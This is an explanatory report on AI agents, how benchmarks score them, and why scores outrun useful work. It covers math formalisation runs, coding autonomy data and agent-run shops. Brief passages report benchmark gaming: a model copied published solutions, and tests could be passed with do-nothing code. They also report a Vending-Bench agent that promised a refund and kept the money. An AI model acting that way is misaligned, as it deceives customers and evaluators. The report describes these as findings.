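# AI agents and the gap between test scores and useful work

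## What an AI agent is, and what the gap consists of

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. From one instruction, an agent can search a set of files, edit a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For several years, models have scored higher on benchmarks than their useful work would suggest, a difference this report calls the gap. Some people expect agents that finish whole tasks to close the gap, while others expect it to last.

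### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand and calls the model at set points, whereas in an agent the model's output determines what happens next. The distinction is blurry in practice, and *AI Agents That Matter* treats a system as more of an agent the less supervision it needs and the more the model controls what it does.

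Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a website's login page reject any password ending in a space. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles such requests. For the login bug, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. The software around the model puts together a prompt. It holds standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and the programmer's request.
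2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. In this case it requests a run of the project's tests.
3. The software runs the tests, one of which fails, and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The model processes the longer prompt and requests the file that handles logins. The software opens the file and adds its text too.
5. The model requests an edit to the line that strips spaces from passwords, and then another run of the tests.
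6. The tests pass. The model produces a short message to the programmer with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Real runs are less direct than this. In the example in ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the agent has to fix a style error partway through and test again.

The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, and nothing in the loop confirms that the bug is gone. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, lists "declaring a half-finished job done" among the typical failures, alongside losing track of an earlier decision and drifting from the goal. Developers often add an external stopping rule, such as a maximum number of steps, but that only limits how long a failing run can continue.

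Each pass through the loop also sends more text than the last, because Codex resends the whole history every time. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens (the word fragments that models process), the last prompt is about *nk* tokens long, but the total sent over the run is *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. Two hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each make a final prompt of 200,000 tokens and a total of about 20 million. OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation when the start of the prompt has not changed, so the amount of computation grows roughly linearly with the number of steps. Every model still has a context window, a maximum amount of text per query, and when a run nears it Codex replaces the history with a condensed version, which may omit a detail the agent needs later.

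### What the harness adds

The software around the model is called the harness, or "scaffold" in some sources. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as the software that determines what the model sees, how the model's actions are executed, and when the attempt ends. Harnesses differ a good deal in how they do this. mini-SWE-agent, a popular minimal harness, gives the model a single command-line tool and never trims the history. Anthropic's Claude Code supplies long instructions and separate tools for reading and editing files, and it condenses the history automatically.

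Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But most such comparisons use one run per harness, and an agent's results vary from run to run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. The harness did make a difference for some models. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. The effect on cost also depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest on some models and three to four times as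 much on another.

The choice of harness may matter less in coding than in other tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked under different harnesses, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement. The figure was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another made of web-browsing tasks, though with wide margins of error. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together, and a company that runs the same model in its own harness can't count on the same result.

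### How a benchmark turns attempts into a score

SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of coding agents, shows how such tests work. Each task is based on a change that programmers made to a public software project. The agent gets a written instruction and a copy of the project from before the change. It never sees the original solution or the tests that will grade its work. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which catches fixes that break something else. When the agent stops, a program applies its changes to the project and runs the tests. The score is the share of tasks on which the agent's changes pass every test.

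*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or dropped 480 of them. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solves all but four of the remaining 642 tasks, a score of 99.4%.

Their repairs also show why a task that is easy to score automatically tends to be well specified. A program can mark an attempt fairly only if the instruction includes everything the tests check, and in 141 of the original tasks it did not. One task was to write code that lists the applications on a Mac. The agents followed the instruction and reported a program as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", and the instruction didn't include that rule. The reviewers repaired such tasks by adding the missing rule to the instruction, or dropped them if the addition would have given away the solution. This makes the test fair, but it also removes a part of ordinary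 work, since finding out what the client meant by a vague request is often a good share of the job.

Tasks that are easy to score also tend to be self-contained, because every attempt has to begin from the same state. The agent works in an isolated copy of the project, with no colleagues to ask and no other work going on. Isolation also keeps agents from copying published solutions. In an earlier round of the audit, a leading model copied the solution from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those passes held up once the reviewers blocked access.

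Human judges only partly loosen these constraints. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines three benchmarks of professional work outside coding. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare the agent's result with a professional's, on tasks that take people seven hours on average. In APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, a second AI model checks the result against a list of required facts, and the designers add irrelevant files to imitate a messy office. The third, the Remote Labor Index, uses past freelance projects. All three still give the agent one fixed request and grade one set of outputs, with no back-and-forth and no company policies to consider. Brand and Burnham expect real usefulness to rise along with scores, but they doubt that a high score would mean the automation of a whole profession. Ehud Reiter, in *benchmarks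 distract us from what matters* (2025), repeats an observation from a review of AI in law that the abilities that would matter most in that field are the hardest to measure.

### Three steps at which value can be lost

Three steps separate a benchmark score from a benefit to whoever pays for the agent: transfer, acceptance and output. Value can be lost at each step.

Transfer is the step from the test to real tasks. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists parts of a programmer's work that a coding benchmark leaves out, including private code that the model has never processed, the team's own conventions and many competing tools. A high score shows that a model can repair well-documented faults in popular public projects, and the article recommends using it to rule models out and never to make the final choice. An average can also hide how an agent fails. Arvind Narayanan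 (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, observes that an agent with 70% accuracy may always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which a company could safely hand over, or may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which he calls "pretty useless" for deployment. The benchmarks he examined do not distinguish between these cases. Scores can also understate what agents can do, as they did when the faulty tests in the old SWE-Bench Pro rejected correct work.

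Acceptance is whether someone would take an agent's completed work without correcting it. Work can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. Dan and colleagues found one task, a component for storing and retrieving data, whose tests an agent could pass with a storage function that did nothing and a retrieval function that always returned an empty result. No reviewer would accept that code. Most cases are subtler, such as code that works but ignores the structure of the rest of the system. For this reason, Anthropic recommends that people review code even when automatic tests exist. The time a person spends checking or correcting the work reduces the value of the result.

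Output is what the whole organisation produces, and an agent's acceptable work may not increase it. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes integration, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. He estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the work. If agents reduced that third to nothing and the rest stayed the same, a team could produce at most 1.5 times as much, because each product would still take two thirds of the original effort. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are growing, which would lower that limit.

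Suppose an agent scores 95% on a benchmark and completes 80 of every 100 tasks at a particular company, where managers accept 50 of those results without changes. The company may still release no more software than last year if every release needs approval from the same three people. A better model could increase the number of tasks completed and results accepted without speeding up approvals. The steps also need different evidence, with transfer measured by trials on real tasks, acceptance by the judgement of people who would pay for the work, and output by figures from firms and whole economies.

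### How the puzzle arose

The gap between test scores and useful work is older than today's agents. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* put the new model at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, the test that lawyers in much of the United States must pass. Its predecessor had scored at about the 10th. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, from the newsletter AI Snake Oil, objected that OpenAI might have tested the model on questions from its training data, and that exams made for people are a poor measure of machines anyway. Eric Martínez re-examined the result in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*. According to the summary in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), he put the model at the 68th percentile among people who sat the exam in July, and at the 15th on the written parts when compared with qualified attorneys. Martínez remarked in NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4’s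 Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that the written parts are the closest to a lawyer's daily work.

Scores still kept climbing, but the economy showed little sign of it. Shunyu Yao, who had helped create SWE-bench and several early agents, called this "the utility problem" in his essay *The Second Half*. He suspected a simple cause, which was that tests differ from real settings in basic ways. In an earlier interview, quoted in *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said he thought a disappointing economic impact was unlikely, but that if it happened, he would attribute it to poor reliability.

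A model that passes an exam still leaves a person to turn its answers into finished work. Agents looked like a remedy because they might do that part too. Many people hailed 2025 as the year of agents, but the first results were modest. *Computer Use*, an essay from that year, put agents that operate a computer through its screen at 30 to 60% on mostly simple academic tests, while many uses would need 95% or more. Opinion then changed quickly. Wiblin, a podcast host, recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

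A year on, the best agents solve nearly every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2. In November 2026, four economists at the US Federal Reserve wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity growth "appear[s] to be small so far" (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). Most of their analysis dates from June, and they also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the small effect reflects slow adoption as well as any shortfall in what agents deliver to the firms that use them. It is not yet clear whether agents that finish whole tasks will close the gap between test scores and useful work or, if they don't, whether the loss will come at transfer, acceptance or output.

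## What agents now do without close supervision

Agents have completed their largest jobs in mathematics, where a program can check the result and people gave only high-level directions. In everyday coding, an agent typically works for less than a minute before it stops and a person takes over. Agents have run small shops for weeks at a time, but the first one lost money, and some of the agents' mistakes were very strange.

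### Mathematics with a proof checker

The checker in these projects is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Formalisation means rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language. It is slow work for people because proofs written for human readers skip many obvious steps that Lean requires.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even in the proof checker Lean, an agent must take two numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, and supply a whole number *k* for which 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*. If the agent writes *k* = *m* + *n*, Lean confirms the equation and accepts the proof. If it writes *k* = *mn*, Lean stops at that line and prints the equation it could not confirm, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn*. The message enters the agent's next prompt, as a failed software test would, and the agent can try something else without a person having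 to read the failed attempt. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), an agent with access to Lean's tools outperformed general-purpose models without them.

An error message shows only that one attempt has failed. If the statement is false, every attempt will fail, but Lean has no general way to report that it is false. Lean also doesn't check whether a statement means what mathematicians intend. An agent could prove an easier theorem under a famous name and Lean would accept it, so people or other agents have to check the statements.

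In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, Anthropic reported the following month. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of formal proofs. A separate program confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement of it.

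According to Anthropic's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the staff wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, and then occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and the proofs. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day one agent found a mistake in another's planned argument, and the second agent dropped that approach. The agents' forecasts were too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, Mazur's theorem, and they finished the step that evening.

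The first attempts at the project had failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University helped build. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia lab, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones, and any other agent can look up which of them are ready to work on. The same kind of model had failed without this record of the project, so the later success was partly due to the harness.

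Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise the theorem by hand, called the result extraordinary. According to The Next Web, he also said that it shows only what formalisation can now do and reveals nothing about mathematics itself. The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one. Lean has confirmed that the proof is correct, but most of the agents' code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, so the community that might maintain and reuse it would first have to rework it.

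Three months later, Anthropic ran the job again with 1,000 agents and an early version of a newer model. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output and a proof one-seventh as long. This time no researcher steered the work, and the agents had a general-purpose database instead of Prove2Me. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left. Of the mathematical projects, this one came closest to running unattended. But the agents started with much more: the definitions they needed, a one-sentence sketch of the route, 47 smaller results from the August run, and 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. Comparing the two running times is therefore not a fair way to measure how much the models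 improved. Staff had to stop or restart more than half of the runs in which 100 agents shared one machine, because the machine kept running out of memory, disk space or processing power.

Axiom Math worked on a longer proof, the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all, and its proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). People seem to have done more here than in the Fermat run, since *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*,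 by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 contributors and includes the initial blueprint that staff gave the agents.

The work exposed many small errors in the published articles, such as misprints and missing assumptions, and 34 more serious discrepancies that the team had to resolve. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but whose published proof was wrong (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Axiom's proof takes a different route, so even a formalisation can involve more than translation. Nine days after this release, Axiom published *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which formalises a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry.

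Both teams started from proofs that people had already found, but OpenAI's agents had to find one themselves. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. On September 5, 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that it can. Under a smooth outside force, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The search took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and another model needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reports a controversy around the result but says the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the proof.

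OpenAI's staff did not write the proof, but they made several decisions that shaped the search:

- They chose the problem, and gave different groups of agents different versions of it, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof.
- When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from the other open Millennium Prize problems and gave them that solution.
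- They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to the others.
- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the search in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the agents' output across all the problems they tried, about 300 billion tokens, would cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million, went to the Navier–Stokes work. The 88 hours cover only the attempt that worked. OpenAI had started on every open Millennium problem and put its resources where the early results looked best.

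People can be much more involved in an academic project. In *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, Araújo, Hůla and colleagues used agents to catalogue small semigroups, which are simple algebraic structures with one operation. The agents settled all 17,282 cases with up to six elements, and the proof assistant Lean checked the proofs. Over three months, the researchers sent about 1,100 prompts, or roughly 12 a day, to choose targets, approve changes and restart agents that had stalled.

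### Coding and office work

In one experiment, Anthropic left several Claude agents unattended to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. A script restarted each agent whenever it stopped, though one agent accidentally shut down the script that was restarting it. *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* reports that the project used 16 agents over 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the Linux operating system, a demanding test that can be scored automatically.

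Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code works in everyday use after starting on a message before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one in a thousand stretches of work exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell slightly as the number of users doubled.

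These times depend on the users as well as the model. The longest stretches grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. The company concludes that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them. Its internal figures also support this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But running time is a poor measure of how much work an agent has done, because a 45-second stretch may only mean that the user wanted something small, and a faster model finishes sooner.

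People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each action in advance. Approving each action may not have been much of a safeguard, since users accept 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In auto mode, a separate program screens actions for danger so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic has since announced that auto mode will be the default on most of its paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

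Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how people and agents divided the work in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each message from the user led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Messages from experts in the subject led to 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices.

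Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. The share spent installing, running and monitoring software grew from 14% to 21%. Lawyers, managers and salespeople were among the fastest-growing groups of users outside software.

The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. When sessions were led by someone with at least intermediate knowledge, 91 to 92% at least partly achieved the user's aim. On the strictest measure, which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 28 to 33% of these sessions succeeded, compared with 15% for novices. Many of the other sessions may have gone well without leaving such evidence. A Claude model made all these judgements by reading transcripts, and Anthropic does not know whether anyone later used the work.

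Both studies cover only Anthropic's customers, so they may not describe people who use Codex or other companies' agents. The second also leaves out sessions in which no person takes part. This is a serious omission for measuring unsupervised work, and Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity. Some of them are probably long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one proposed change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code.

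Newer products are designed for even longer runs. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch, and software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have completed. But those engineers took part in the migrations, and the announcement does not report how often they intervened. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for users, still includes a section on what to do when the model stops before the work is done.

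### Shops run by agents

Running a shop is harder, because the agent has to deal with customers and suppliers who want something from it. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office chat, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold novelty metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also didn't take a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

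Results had improved by the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs had mostly ended the shop's loss-making weeks. Anthropic had also appointed a second agent as chief executive, but it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. Fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, helped more. The shop agent still nearly agreed to a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, before a member of staff pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Also in December 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* described its own trial of the system. Its reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and the business ended with a loss of more than $1,000.

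Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench, which allows a fairer comparison because every model faces the same market. In its second version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. The first shop agent erred by being too generous, whereas Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund and then kept the money. Developers have since released several stronger models, so these amounts probably understate what a current agent would earn.

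### Agents that companies have deployed

Most companies that use agents supervise them closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who work on such systems and studied 20 deployments in detail. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. About 70% used an off-the-shelf model with instructions and no further training, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Respondents named reliability as their greatest difficulty. The ten steps are a limit on the agent, often a deliberate one, so they are not comparable to the average of ten actions per message in Claude Code, where some messages lead to more than 100 actions.

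Anthropic's autonomy study also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers built. Software engineering accounted for almost half of them, and no other field for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67%) than in the simplest work (87%), perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical. Anthropic could not see what happened outside its own system, so some of these actions may have been tests, and people may have reviewed others later.

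Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but have trouble working together as equals over a long period. The big mathematical projects avoided much of this problem by giving the agents a shared plan or a leader.

### Three conditions that separate the cases

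The cases differ in whether a program can check the result, whether the agent starts with the information it needs, and whether anyone can undo its mistakes.

| Work | Checkable result | Self-contained inputs | Reversible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Yes, at every step | Mostly, with some guidance from staff | Yes, a failed proof costs only time and computing |
| Compiler | Largely, by compiling existing programs | Yes | Yes |
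| Everyday coding | Partly, where good tests exist | Often not, so users add what is missing | Usually, until the software is in use |
| Office shop | Only through profits, which come late | No, customers and suppliers keep changing the situation | Often not, once money or goods have gone |

The longest runs with the least human help meet all three conditions, and the shop meets none of them fully, so these cases alone can't show which condition matters most. The cases also differ in resources, since nobody has spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 agents to run an office shop. Companies are also more likely to publish a famous proof than a failed attempt at one.

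The Claude Code data are a better clue because they record why the work stopped. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was usually to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A better checker would not have prevented most of these stops, since the agent lacked information or a decision that only the user could give. Irreversible mistakes look like a smaller obstacle, but the 0.8% figure is low partly because people keep agents away from irreversible actions.

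If missing information is the main limit, people can sometimes supply it by preparing the task better. Axiom's staff wrote a blueprint before their agents started, and the November run of the Fermat project began with a list of milestones and definitions. The 24 days and the 28.7 hours don't include the time spent on this preparation.

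## The case that agents will close the gap

People who expect agents to close the gap think models already have much of the ability that office work requires, and mainly lack the means to apply it. They also point out that the length of the tasks agents can complete has been growing exponentially, and that an agent that can check its own work doesn't have to get it right the first time.

### The drop-in remote worker

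Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first of these arguments in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4, then a leading model, to "a smart new hire that just showed up 5 minutes ago". A new hire who hasn't read the company's documents or looked at its code isn't much help yet. A month later they are productive, though no smarter. Aschenbrenner calls a model like this "hobbled" and calls fixing the problem "unhobbling".

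His reasoning has four steps:

1. Models improve at a fairly steady rate as companies train them with more computing power and better algorithms.
2. Much of a model's ability goes unused, because it lacks tools, knowledge of the particular job and time to work on it.
3. Developers can supply these things, perhaps with fairly small changes to training and software.
4. A model that has them can do a job as a remote employee would, so an employer can take it on with little reorganisation.

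For the second step, he cited tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The same underlying model, GPT-4, completed 5% of METR's agent tasks in its raw form, 20% in the version OpenAI released, and nearly 40% with further training and better tools.

The third step depends most on how long a model can keep working. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could use before losing track of a task equal a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens would equal months. He suspected that a little extra training in planning and double-checking might be enough for models to use millions. This part of the forecast has held up well. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, equal to more than 10,000 years of one person's working time at his rate, though thousands of agents shared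 the work.

Knowledge of the job has been harder to supply. People who interrupt Claude Code still do so most often to give it missing technical context or a correction. Improving the harness, the software around the model, may not help much more in coding either, since Liu and Han found that switching harnesses changed no more results than rerunning the same one. But they compared harnesses that already had the basic tools, on tasks that didn't require months of familiarity with a company.

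The fourth step would close the gap. Companies using today's agents have to change their workflows and build new systems, which is slow. Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" would join the company's chat, read its shared documents, use its ordinary programs and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He thinks this worker could arrive before companies have finished adapting to the weaker models, in which case the economic value of AI would jump instead of rising smoothly.

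If he is right, the gap should stay wide until shortly before it closes. Both he and people who expect the gap to last would therefore predict the small effect on productivity that the Federal Reserve economists found in 2026, so the finding supports neither view over the other. His dates are easier to test. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, but allowed that unhobbling might fall short and leave "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

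### If tasks keep getting longer

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is close to Aschenbrenner's working time. It is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon among public models at up to 27 hours, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

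If that rate continues, the horizon after *m* months will be 27 × 2^(*m*/3.6) hours. In a year it would double 3.3 times, growing about tenfold to some 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. It would reach a full working year of 2,000 hours around October 2028. Employers rarely give one person an assignment that takes longer than that.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, put the historical doubling time at about 210 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. At that pace, the horizon would be only about 90 hours after a year. The starting horizon matters less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human working times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling time. Such an error would shift every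 date in the calculation by a little over four months.

A straight extrapolation also assumes that each doubling of task length is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this untrue of short tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling. This mildly supports the extrapolation, since the recent growth has all been in that range, but it can't show what happens with tasks that take months.

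Agents may not need a one-year time horizon to complete a year's work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, argues that few tasks are a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long. Most big software projects, she writes, look like "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would carry it out, keeping records so that none had to keep track of the whole project. If METR's trend continues, the 50% horizon will reach 80 hours around May 2027, though consistent success at that length would come later.

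Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding parts of it that nobody has written down. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no such understanding might take two months. But if the trend continued, tasks of that length would come within the 50% horizon around the end of 2027.

The August run of the Fermat project is the clearest case of agents dividing up a huge job in this way. But the agents had a published proof to follow, and Lean could confirm that each piece fitted the next. An ordinary project has no such guide, and two pieces of software that each pass their own tests can still fail when combined.

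The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied on time horizons in its earlier models but has become less confident in them. It is unclear how long a horizon an AI would need before a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the growth of horizons will accelerate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that programmers were twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that programmers would have to be 20 times as fast before a company would rather lose them than its AI. On those estimates, the extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months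 from August 2026.

The weak point of this method is its estimate of the present speed-up. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast. A METR study measured a gain of only 4 to 20%, though METR thought its participants probably benefited less than most. Starting from 20% instead of Kokotajlo's 100% would delay the result by about a year.

### Checking and retrying

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, the attempts are independent, and a test shows whether each one worked. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten. Copies of the agent can work in parallel, so ten attempts need not take longer than one.

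The benefit is even larger when the agent can check its work partway through a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time will get all 20 right in 12% of runs. If it can recognise a failed step and try again once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole run succeeds 82% of the time. A second retry raises the success rate for the whole run to 98%. This is why Aschenbrenner thought that a modest improvement in error correction could let a model do much longer tasks.

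He also cited a 2021 experiment by Jones with the board game Hex, in which about 16 times as much computation during play could replace 10 times as much in training. If something similar were true of office work, a company could get better results from an existing model by paying to run it for longer. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, which much office work lacks.

The arithmetic depends on two conditions, one of which is that the attempts are independent. If an agent always fails on the same 30% of tasks, as in one of Narayanan's cases, it will fail on them at the tenth attempt too. Varying the approach can help, and OpenAI did this by giving different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

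The check also has to catch mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *f* the share of incorrect attempts that the check accepts. If the check accepts every correct attempt and the agent keeps trying until one passes, the accepted result is correct with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* at 30%, the accepted result is correct 81% of the time if the check misses one mistake in ten, and 46% of the time if it misses half. More attempts can't raise these figures, because the agent stops at the first result that passes, whether or not it is right.

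When Lean checks a proof of a correctly written statement, *f* is practically zero, so in mathematics it makes sense to spend millions of dollars on further attempts. A check of a market analysis or a legal strategy would miss far more errors. An agent planning a wedding might not find out that it had chosen a bad caterer until the guests were eating.

### How the forecasts have turned out

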